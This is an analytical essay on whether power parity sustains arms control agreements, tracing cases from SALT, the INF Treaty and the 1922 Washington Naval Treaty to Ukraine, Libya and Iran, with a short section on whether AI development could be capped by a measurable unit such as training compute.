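So the two sides were unequal in launchers and warheads but roughly equal in their ability to destroy each other after being attacked first. The ABM Treaty protected that ability by limiting each side to two defensive sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. If neither side could block a counterattack, it mattered less that one had a few hundred more missiles. This suggests that the follower had to be able to retaliate but did not have to match the leader's arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate securely, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind.

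Verification had also changed. The United States had been photographing Soviet missile fields from space since 1960, and Lamberth and Scharre note that both 1972 agreements relied on each side's own intelligence, so neither had to admit inspectors. Rough parity and reliable satellites arrived in the same decade, so it is very hard to say which made the agreements possible.

Senator Henry Jackson then objected to the unequal numbers because he feared that the Soviets would put many warheads on their larger missiles and turn their extra launchers into a real advantage. At his urging, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers combined for each side, which became the basis of the SALT II treaty of 1979.

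Here the side with more warheads demanded equality. Jackson had a military argument, but he also had a number that any voter could understand. SALT II set equal ceilings, but the Senate never approved it, mainly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Each side still broadly kept to the treaty until 1986 without being legally bound.

### Zero for both

In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any land-based medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had none deployed in Europe, so the Soviets would have had to destroy their missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy any. They refused, as Truman had refused a similar trade in 1946. American missiles began arriving in Europe in late 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks.

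Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Americans had needed missiles to trade, but they gave up fewer than half as many as the Soviets did. Gorbachev was also trying to cut military spending, and unlike his predecessors he accepted inspectors. Under another Soviet leader, the talks might well have failed even with the same missiles on each side.

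The Biological Weapons Convention had already shown that banning a whole class of weapons for both sides did not guarantee compliance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, the year of SALT I. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992.

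The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty in the same year, 1972, and the Soviet Union broke both. It broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow it. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, Washington made its removal a condition of further agreements, and Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. Violations of the convention were harder to prove, because it had no inspections and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant in satellite images. Parity can give a state the means to punish a violation, but the United States could not use them against a biological programme it could not prove existed.

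### When one side could afford to leave

Like many arms treaties, the ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Finke also finds this type of clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President George W. Bush used the ABM Treaty's clause in December 2001 because he wanted defences against North Korea, Iran and other states that had never been parties to the treaty. It ended for the United States six months later.

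Russia still had about as many long-range nuclear weapons as the United States, but its economy, at market exchange rates, was about 3 per cent the size of the American one, and it could not have matched a national missile defence. President Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. His government kept negotiating and signed a new agreement on warhead numbers in May 2002, about three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The day after it took effect, Russia dropped an earlier treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

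This is fair evidence for the parity thesis, if power means the capacity to build defences. It also fits the repeated game, in which a state leaves once the other side's response would no longer do it much harm. Russia did respond, but very late. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and named the American withdrawal as the reason. By then the United States had installed only 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. The treaty had allowed 100 at one site, but it forbade using them to defend the whole country.

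Parity explains less well why the INF Treaty ended in 2019. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. A balance between the two parties protected neither from a third country's growth.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, set the same limits for the United States and Russia. Each could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too.

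New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026). Washington had passed over the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The US and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, are still roughly equal, and no treaty limits either.

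China says it won't join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put military stockpiles at about 4,300 warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that year that asking China to join three-way talks was "neither reasonable nor realistic", and when New START expired it repeated that China's forces were not on the same level. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese official, said in 2020 that China would gladly take part the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but that this was not going to happen.

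President Trump pressed for a three-way treaty again in November 2026. China was still resisting, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that month and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That statement, which Reagan and Gorbachev also made in 1985, does not limit any country's weapons.

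China's refusal looks like the Soviet one of 1946. A freeze would keep China at about a sixth of the American stockpile, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so waiting should bring it better terms. Yet waiting for parity may not produce a treaty, because parity is harder to define among three powers than between two. If each had 1,000 warheads, a government that feared the other two might act together would see itself facing 2,000 warheads with only 1,000 of its own. American planners already worry about deterring Russia and China at once, and equal ceilings for all three would not remove that worry.

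China is about as far behind the United States today as the Soviet Union was in 1963, when it signed the test ban. China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, when its arsenal was much smaller than it is now. Neither China nor the United States has ratified that treaty, but China has announced no test since. China seems to object to limits on numbers that it hasn't yet reached, so an agreement that restricts something else might not have to wait until it catches up.

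## What happened to treaties that wrote unequal limits into their terms?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battle fleets of five countries and lasted until the end of 1936. In it, Japan accepted a written limit well below that of its main rival, something China refuses to do today. A later agreement between Britain and Germany also set unequal limits and collapsed in less than four years. By contrast, an 1817 agreement that set equal limits on the Great Lakes for two very unequal countries is still in force.

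### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning huge new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop, and scrap many of the ships they had. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these ceilings:

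| | Battleships and battle cruisers (tons) | Share of US limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Most accounts give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, though these tonnages work out to 1.67 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a new battleship for ten years.

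The United States could probably have built more warships than any other power, but President Harding's government wasn't sure that Congress would pay for them. John Maurer argues in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, eds., 1994) that Harding wanted an offer generous enough to persuade Congress to fund the ships if the other powers refused it. Britain gave up its long-held position as the largest naval power because it couldn't easily afford a race that it might lose. Equal limits could also cause resentment, and the French were especially angry at having the same limit as Italy.

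Since 1907, Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one, but Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, accepted 60 per cent. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in the same book, Katō had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that he also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own. Without a treaty, Japan would have faced a ruinous race against a much richer country, which was worse than accepting 60 per cent.

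His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from America's wealth. He reasoned that Japan needed more ships in peacetime because the United States could quickly turn its industry to building warships once a war began, and Japan could not. Kanji thought Japan was entitled to full equality and that 70 per cent was already a concession.

In return for accepting 60 per cent, Japan got a freeze on bases. The United States promised not to strengthen its fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, Guam and its other western Pacific islands. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa and several island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Japan's navy minister thought the freeze mattered more than the ratio. An American critic, in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922, Teaching American History), dismissed the argument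 over 60 or 70 per cent as "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective.

### Why ten percentage points mattered

When two fleets fire at each other, each fleet's fighting strength is roughly proportional to the square of its number of ships, a rule the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. A larger fleet has more guns, and its enemy has to spread fire across more targets. In a worked example on the naval history site NavWeaps, the fleet with less firepower falls further behind as the battle goes on.

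Under this rule, the fighting strength of ten American ships compares with that of seven Japanese ships as 100 to 49, and with that of six as 100 to 36. But the American fleet would first have to cross the Pacific. As Zimm explains in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defender. Ten ships are 43 per cent more than seven, just short of this, but 67 per cent more than six. American planners assumed that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, so ten ships would be as effective as seven after 3,000 miles.

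Neither navy's rule of thumb is Lanchester's, but combining his with the American one shows what was at stake:

| Treaty ratio and distance from the US base | Effective ships, US and Japan | Strength (squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 7, 3,000 miles | 7 and 7 | 49 and 49 |
| 10 to 6, 3,000 miles | 7 and 6 | 49 and 36 |
| 10 to 7, 1,500 miles | 8.5 and 7 | 72 and 49 |

The battle is a draw at 70 per cent, but at 60 per cent the Americans win with about half of their effective strength left. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which Japan has 70 per cent but the United States has built a full fleet base on Guam, halving the distance. Japan would have been worse off in that case than it was at 60 per cent without the base, so the navy minister seems to have made a good trade.

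These numbers are crude because they treat the loss from distance as if three ships in ten had stayed at home. If all ten arrived but each fired 30 per cent less effectively, the Americans would win even against seven Japanese ships, by 70 to 49. Still, the numbers show that a treaty with a ratio of 10 to 6 could leave the two navies close to equal in the waters where they expected to fight. Maurer goes further, saying the treaty gave Japan dominance in the western Pacific. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence against the parity thesis than its ratio suggests.

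### Reading Tokyo's cables

The Americans knew the lowest limit Japan would accept. A secret codebreaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the delegations over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. In a late November cable, Tokyo told its delegates to fall back to 65 per cent if they had to, and then to 60 per cent with a freeze on Pacific defences.

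That let Hughes hold out for 60 without much fear that the talks would collapse. In Fearon's terms, one side no longer had to guess how much the other would lose without a deal. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) judges the decrypts to be of mixed importance, since some came late and repeated what newspapers had already reported, but concludes that they helped move Japan to its minimum position.

The decrypted Japanese cables probably changed the outcome by five or ten percentage points at most. Asada finds that as soon as the navy minister heard Hughes's proposal, he decided Japan had no choice but to accept it. Japan also got the freeze on bases that its fallback instructions asked for. The codebreaking may have done more damage in the longer term. Yardley lost his job in 1929 and published an account of it that became a bestseller in the United States and abroad. The book caused an outcry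 in Japan just as opponents of the naval treaties were gaining strength.

### From Washington to London

The treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit submarines at all, so the navies competed in both. Negotiators at Geneva tried to extend the limits in 1927 but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States, which had equal limits on battleships, could not agree about cruisers.

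A year later a committee of senior Japanese officers reviewed the Washington Treaty and found it "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, both financially and strategically. They reasoned that it was better to hold two far richer powers to a ratio of 10 to 6 than to compete with them freely. This is strong evidence that unequal terms can serve the weaker side, since the report was confidential and the officers had no need to flatter the Americans. They still insisted on a 70 per cent ratio for cruisers and other smaller ships.

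The London Naval Treaty of 1930 came close to meeting Japan's demand for 70 per cent of American tonnage. It gave Japan just under that share in the smaller classes of warship overall, and equality in submarines. The treaty limited Japan to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, but the United States promised to delay building three of its own so that Japan's actual share would stay above 70 per cent until 1936. The parties also agreed in Article 1 to start no replacement battleships before 1937 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps).

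Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval general staff, called the offer the crust of a pie without the filling. It allowed Japan 52,700 tons of submarines, but the navy wanted 78,000 to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Prime Minister Hamaguchi overruled him. Opponents accused the government of infringing the emperor's command of the armed forces, and in November 1930 a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the next year.

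In the talks that followed in 1934, Japan demanded an equal ceiling for all. Britain and the United States refused, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required. It walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, hardly anyone seemed troubled, since American and British leaders were confident of winning any new naval race. Under the treaty's terms, Japan's notice ended it for every party on 31 December 1936.

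### Did the ratio destroy the treaty?

Some in Japan resented the ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Kanji was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. But this resentment was just as strong in 1922, so it can't explain why Japan left in 1934. A higher ratio might not have ended it either, because by the late 1920s Kanji had decided that even 70 per cent was too little.

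Politics inside Japan explains the timing better. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and no later navy minister had his authority over the admirals. The cuts also made enemies. The naval academy admitted less than a fifth as many cadets in 1922 as in 1921, and three of the young officers involved in the coup attempt of May 1932, in which Prime Minister Inukai was murdered, came from the classes affected by the reductions. A navy minister hostile to the treaties then forced many of the treaties' supporters out of the navy.

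The Depression helped Japan's hardliners. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May compares the American economy to a battery that powered all the international settlements of the 1920s. When that economy slumped, Japan had less to gain from friendship with Washington and London. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the political settlement in East Asia that had accompanied the naval limits began to break down.

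Cheating mattered less. No country hid an extra battleship, even though the treaty had no inspectors and only required countries to report the dates and dimensions of new ships. But Zimm writes that two Japanese carriers listed at 10,500 tons exceeded 18,000, and that one class of cruisers was at least 1,000 tons over the limit. Zimm thinks these overweight designs gave Japan another reason to leave.

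The balance of power had also shifted. The United States had not built all the cruisers and destroyers it was allowed, so by 1936 the two fleets were close to 10 to 7 in total tonnage. Japan left when it had roughly the ratio its navy had always wanted, much as the parity thesis would predict of a rising follower. But its long-term prospects were as poor as the committee had warned in 1928. In December 1941 the United States was building eight battleships and five carriers, while Japan was building four battleships and three carriers.

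The promise of cooperation and a government able to overrule its admirals had helped make up for the inequality, but both were gone by 1934. The freeze on bases still held but was not enough on its own to sustain the treaty. I mostly blame domestic politics and the Depression, and the treaty's opponents used the ratio as their slogan.

### What the limits achieved

The treaty stopped a battleship race that all three leading navies had been preparing for. Some analysts doubt this; Bruce Berkowitz argues that voters and parliaments would have refused to pay for the ships anyway. Maurer replies that the British government had reluctantly decided to compete if arms control failed, and expected to build at least eight new capital ships even with an agreement. Attempts at a naval deal had failed in 1919, so nobody could take one for granted.

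The limits saved money, but Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that they also slowed British and American rearmament in the 1930s. Congress was partly to blame, since it did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed.

### Thirty-five per cent for Germany

In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Empire's naval tonnage. For submarines the limit was 45 per cent, and Germany could later claim equality. The overall limit was a much lower share than Japan's, but it was a large gain for Germany because the Treaty of Versailles had left it with a small coastal fleet and no submarines.

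Britain hoped to cap a German build-up that it did not expect to prevent. The cap barely constrained Hitler at first, because German shipyards needed years to reach it, so his compliance showed little about what he would do once the limit began to bind. Germany also cheated on the size of individual ships. The battleship *Bismarck* was officially 35,000 tons but actually displaced more than 41,000.

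In January 1939 Hitler approved a plan for a fleet far beyond the agreed ratio. He denounced the agreement on 28 April, four weeks after Britain had promised to defend Poland. German tonnage was still well below 35 per cent, so the limit had not yet constrained him. He had hoped that the agreement would keep Britain from opposing him in Europe, and it no longer could. The commitment problem was severe because Germany was rising and its government meant to overturn the European order that the agreement was supposed to protect. A higher limit would have done little to change that aim.

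### Equal limits on the Great Lakes

In 1817 Britain had the strongest navy in the world and the United States had a small one, yet the Rush-Bagot Agreement set identical limits for both on the lakes between the United States and Canada. Each country could keep one warship on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No ship could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. Either country could leave on six months' notice.

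On the lakes, Britain and the United States were much closer to equal. Britain's ocean fleet could not sail up the rapids of the St Lawrence River, so both sides had to build their warships there during the War of 1812. By the end of the war, Britain had a 112-gun ship on Lake Ontario. Another shipbuilding race would have been expensive for both sides, and neither could easily have hidden its shipbuilding from the other.

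Local equality helps to explain why they signed, but not why the agreement survived. The United States later became far stronger than Canada, including on the lakes. By then the limits did little to protect Canada or constrain the United States, since an American army could have crossed the border without warships. The two countries also settled their larger disputes by other means. In November 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, Washington gave notice that it would leave, then withdrew the notice before it took effect. Later governments reinterpreted the rules to allow training ships and armed Coast Guard patrols. An agreement about something more valuable might not have survived so much reinterpretation.

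### Does AI have anything like tonnage?

Before a 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned against any formal limits on AI. Its article *AI Dialogue with China* argues that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" for AI. An inspector can learn little about what a model can do by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a research programme that breaks a treaty can look just like one that obeys it. The article also cites the Washington Treaty as a warning that limits favour whichever side is willing to leave.

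The history supports only part of this. Japan gave two years' notice, and its departure freed the other parties from the Washington limits on the same day. Japan gained a few years of relative naval strength, then faced an American building programme it could not match.

Tonnage was also a poorer measure of power than the argument implies. The negotiators first had to define it, as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Britain and the United States had equal limits, yet Zimm describes calculations from the 1920s in which the British fleet had three to six times the fighting strength of the American one at long range, because its guns could shoot further. Tonnage still worked as a treaty limit because governments could measure it, and because battleships took years to build in shipyards that everyone knew about.

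AI also has an input that can be counted, the computing power used in training. But Finke expects better algorithms and training data to keep improving AI even if computing power is capped. Shipbuilders under the Washington Treaty also got around their limits, by improving old battleships and building more cruisers. Rivals could see a new cruiser, but a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. R Street is right about that danger, even though a usable unit exists. Negotiators would probably have to revise a computing cap much more often than the naval powers revised their tonnage limits.

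## What happens when the weaker side disarms and the stronger side keeps its power?

The naval treaties limited every party, though some more than others. But a state that has lost a war or is under heavy pressure may have to disarm while its rival keeps all its weapons. Some of these arrangements failed because the weaker side evaded the terms and rearmed, as Germany did after the First World War. In others, the weaker side did give something up, and the stronger side later attacked it or withdrew what it had offered in return.

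### Germany outlasts the inspectors

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers. Ordinary soldiers had to serve for 12 years, so the army couldn't build up a reserve by training new men every year. The treaty also banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. It was legally binding, but Germany signed only because the Allies threatened to resume the war. The treaty described German disarmament as a step towards limits for all countries, and German governments complained for years that the victors had not cut their own armies to match.

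Allied inspectors began work in Germany in 1920 and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. Meanwhile, the German army hid weapons and later trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. A German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines for foreign buyers, which preserved the skills Germany would need to build its own. The inspectors knew about many violations, but by the mid-1920s Britain and France cared more about reconciliation than enforcement. The inspectors left in 1927, and the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early.

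Hitler came to power in 1933. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would use conscription to build an army of 36 divisions, or more than half a million men. Britain, France and Italy protested. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the Treaty of Versailles allowed.

Germany had given up little that it couldn't replace. It still had its factories, its engineers and a larger population than France, so the parity thesis would predict that it would eventually break the treaty's limits. But the timing of the Allied withdrawal also matters, because enforcement had made up for the lack of balance between the two sides. The Allies removed their inspectors and troops before Germany had rearmed on any large scale, when they could still have enforced the treaty fairly easily.

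### Iraq disarms and nobody believes it

In 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council issued a binding order for Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. In return, the Council would lift its ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, once it agreed that Iraq had complied.

Iraq evaded the terms at first. It declared some weapons and hid others, then secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, leaving few usable records. Inspectors destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions. In 1996 they also demolished a factory that had made biological agents as part of a programme Iraq had denied until 1995.

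The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and returned in November 2002. They carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, also found none and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended.

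Compliance did not protect Iraq, partly because it had destroyed its weapons in secret and could no longer prove what it had destroyed. After years of Iraqi lies, few governments would take its word. Saddam also wanted Iran to think that he might still have some weapons, and Coe and Vaynman point out that full cooperation with inspectors would have exposed his own security arrangements.

It was also doubtful that disarming would end the sanctions. American officials said during the 1990s that sanctions should stay for as long as Saddam did, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy. Iraq therefore had little to gain from full compliance. A more convincing bluff would not have prevented the invasion either, since the United States expected its troops to face chemical weapons in 2003 and invaded anyway.

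### When the stronger side breaks its word

In each of the following cases, a state gave up weapons, or the means to make them, and a stronger state later turned on it:

| | What it was offered | Legal force | What it gave up | Leverage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage, 149 BC | Freedom, its own laws and its land | None, since Carthage had surrendered unconditionally | Its weapons and 300 hostages | City walls and workshops |
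| Ukraine, 1994 | Respect for its borders and no use of force | Disputed, with no means of enforcement | About 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads | Its conventional army and foreign support |
| Libya, 2003 | An end to sanctions and isolation | No treaty | Centrifuges, uranium and a bomb design | Oil and some mustard gas |
| Iran, 2015 | Relief from sanctions | A political commitment, endorsed by the Security Council | A reactor core and most of its enriched uranium | Stored centrifuges and expertise |

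In the starkest case, Carthage surrendered to Rome in the hope of avoiding war. It had broken an earlier treaty by fighting its neighbour Numidia without Rome's permission, and Rome had already decided to attack. The Romans asked first for children of leading families as hostages, and then for weapons. According to Appian, a Greek historian who wrote about three centuries later, the Carthaginians handed over 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults. Once they had the weapons, the Roman consuls ordered the Carthaginians to leave the city so that Rome could destroy it, and to settle about 15 kilometres from the sea.

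In Appian's account, a consul explained that Rome had promised to spare the people, not the buildings. The Carthaginians shut their gates, made new weapons and held out for three years. Rome took the city in 146 BC, destroyed it and sold the survivors as slaves. Appian's figures may be inflated, but it is clear enough that each concession Rome extracted made the next demand harder to refuse, as in Fearon's model of disputes over territory.

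### Ukraine trades away warheads it could not fire

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996, and received reactor fuel and American help dismantling the missiles.

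American negotiators insisted on calling the promises "assurances" rather than "guarantees", because a guarantee might have obliged the United States to fight. If someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons or threatened to, the signatories would seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If any other question arose about the promises, they would consult. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to join the consultations that Ukraine requested. Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution that year might have created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which the memorandum did not require, but no troops to fight.

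When Ukraine disarmed, it gave up the chance of a nuclear deterrent rather than a working one. It could not have fired the missiles in 1994, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles, so Ukraine could perhaps have gained control of the warheads or made new ones in time. But it would have had to do this during an economic collapse, with both Washington and Moscow against it and Russia tempted to strike before it finished, so it might have lost the chance anyway. The security assurances it got in return depended on Russia's intentions staying the same, and the other signatories had not agreed to defend Ukraine if those intentions changed.

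### Libya and the lesson others drew from it

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States and Britain largely delivered what they had offered. Washington lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

In 2011, when Gaddafi's forces were attacking a popular uprising, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO and its partners bombed his forces for months, and rebels killed him that October. Neither the United States nor Britain had publicly promised to help him survive a revolt, so Libya is a weaker example of a broken promise than Ukraine. By 2011 they no longer needed the bargain, because Libya had no weapons programme left to trade, and they had new reasons to want Gaddafi gone.

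A nuclear bomb might have kept NATO away, but Libya was far from having one. Most of its centrifuge parts were still in boxes, and it had not enriched a useful amount of uranium. If Gaddafi had refused the deal, he would probably have faced the same uprising with heavier sanctions and still no bomb. North Korea's government nevertheless said in March 2011 that the West had used the deal to disarm Libya before attacking it. A government that believes this will want more than a written promise before it disarms.

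### Iran keeps its side, and then does not

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted these main limits:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. Weapons need about 90 per cent.
- It would keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms for 15 years, after sending about 11 tonnes to Russia.
- It would enrich with about 5,000 of its 19,000 or so centrifuges for 10 years and put most of the others into storage.
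- It would remove the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium and fill it with concrete.

American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb, which gave the other parties more time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, except that it twice slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance.

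President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, calling it the "worst deal ever" and saying he would get better terms covering Iran's missiles and allied militias, according to ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). He could do this alone because the Senate had never approved the deal as a treaty. The other parties stayed in, but foreign banks and companies feared losing access to the American market, so US sanctions cut off most of the trade Iran had expected.

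Iran waited a year after the United States left the nuclear deal before it began to exceed the deal's limits. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. It could do this because it had kept its centrifuges. In a repeated game, the prospect of such a response should deter the stronger side from leaving. It did not deter Washington, and Iran's larger programme then became a reason to attack Iran.

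The deal's critics reasonably objected that some limits would lapse after 10 years and others after 15, and that Iran could then lawfully build a large enrichment programme with a very short path to a bomb. Iran had promised never to make one, but the limits that gave others time to react would be gone. This is a commitment problem on the weaker side, since sanctions relief would have made Iran richer in the meantime. But the US withdrawal brought the danger forward, and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent about a decade before the 3.67 per cent limit was due to expire.

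In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate duty to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a veto-proof procedure in the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions.

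The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck targets in Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). Under the memorandum, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the two governments had 60 days to agree on the remaining terms.

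Even the promised sanctions relief was unclear. The published text committed the United States to "terminate all types of sanctions", but officials who read a draft to journalists had spoken of waiving sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting resumed within about two weeks. Negotiators met to discuss how to carry out the memorandum, but it expired on 17 August without the planned peace talks opening, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

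The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal. Shortly before, Iran's foreign minister had said he saw no need to meet the Americans "at this stage". Vice President Vance blamed the war, which had raised consumer prices, for Republican losses in the midterm elections. Iran clearly still had some leverage, more from the strait than from its nuclear programme, but that leverage did not prevent the war.

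The inspectors also know less than they did under the 2015 deal. Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and its uranium enriched to near weapons grade remains unaccounted for. According to Murphy, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year and inspectors have never seen. Their first visit was scheduled for the day Israel attacked.

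### Do imposed settlements last?

These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they can't show how often imposed terms fail. Several political scientists have studied larger samples using survival analysis, which estimates how a factor changes the risk that peace will break down at any moment, given that it has lasted until then.

Imposed settlements were the most stable kind in Quackenbush and Venteicher's (2008) *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, which examined the periods of peace after 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. The outcome of the dispute had no significant effect on stability. Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, found that trade made renewed conflict less likely after imposed settlements but had no overall effect after negotiated ones. Germany and Japan after 1945 can't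 explain their result, because both countries drop out of the data after their defeat.

Who imposes a settlement affects whether it lasts. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they came about through pressure from a third party, and lasted longer if the battles had consistently gone the same way. They argue that monitoring and penalties will often not be enough if one side believes another war would bring it better terms. This fits Powell's model well, since both sides can learn from a consistent run of battles what terms their relative power can support.

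Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared ceasefires that began under outside pressure between 1914 and 2001 with similar ones that began without it. Ceasefires reached under diplomatic pressure tended to break down, while those reached under military pressure tended to last longer. Economic pressure had no long-run effect.

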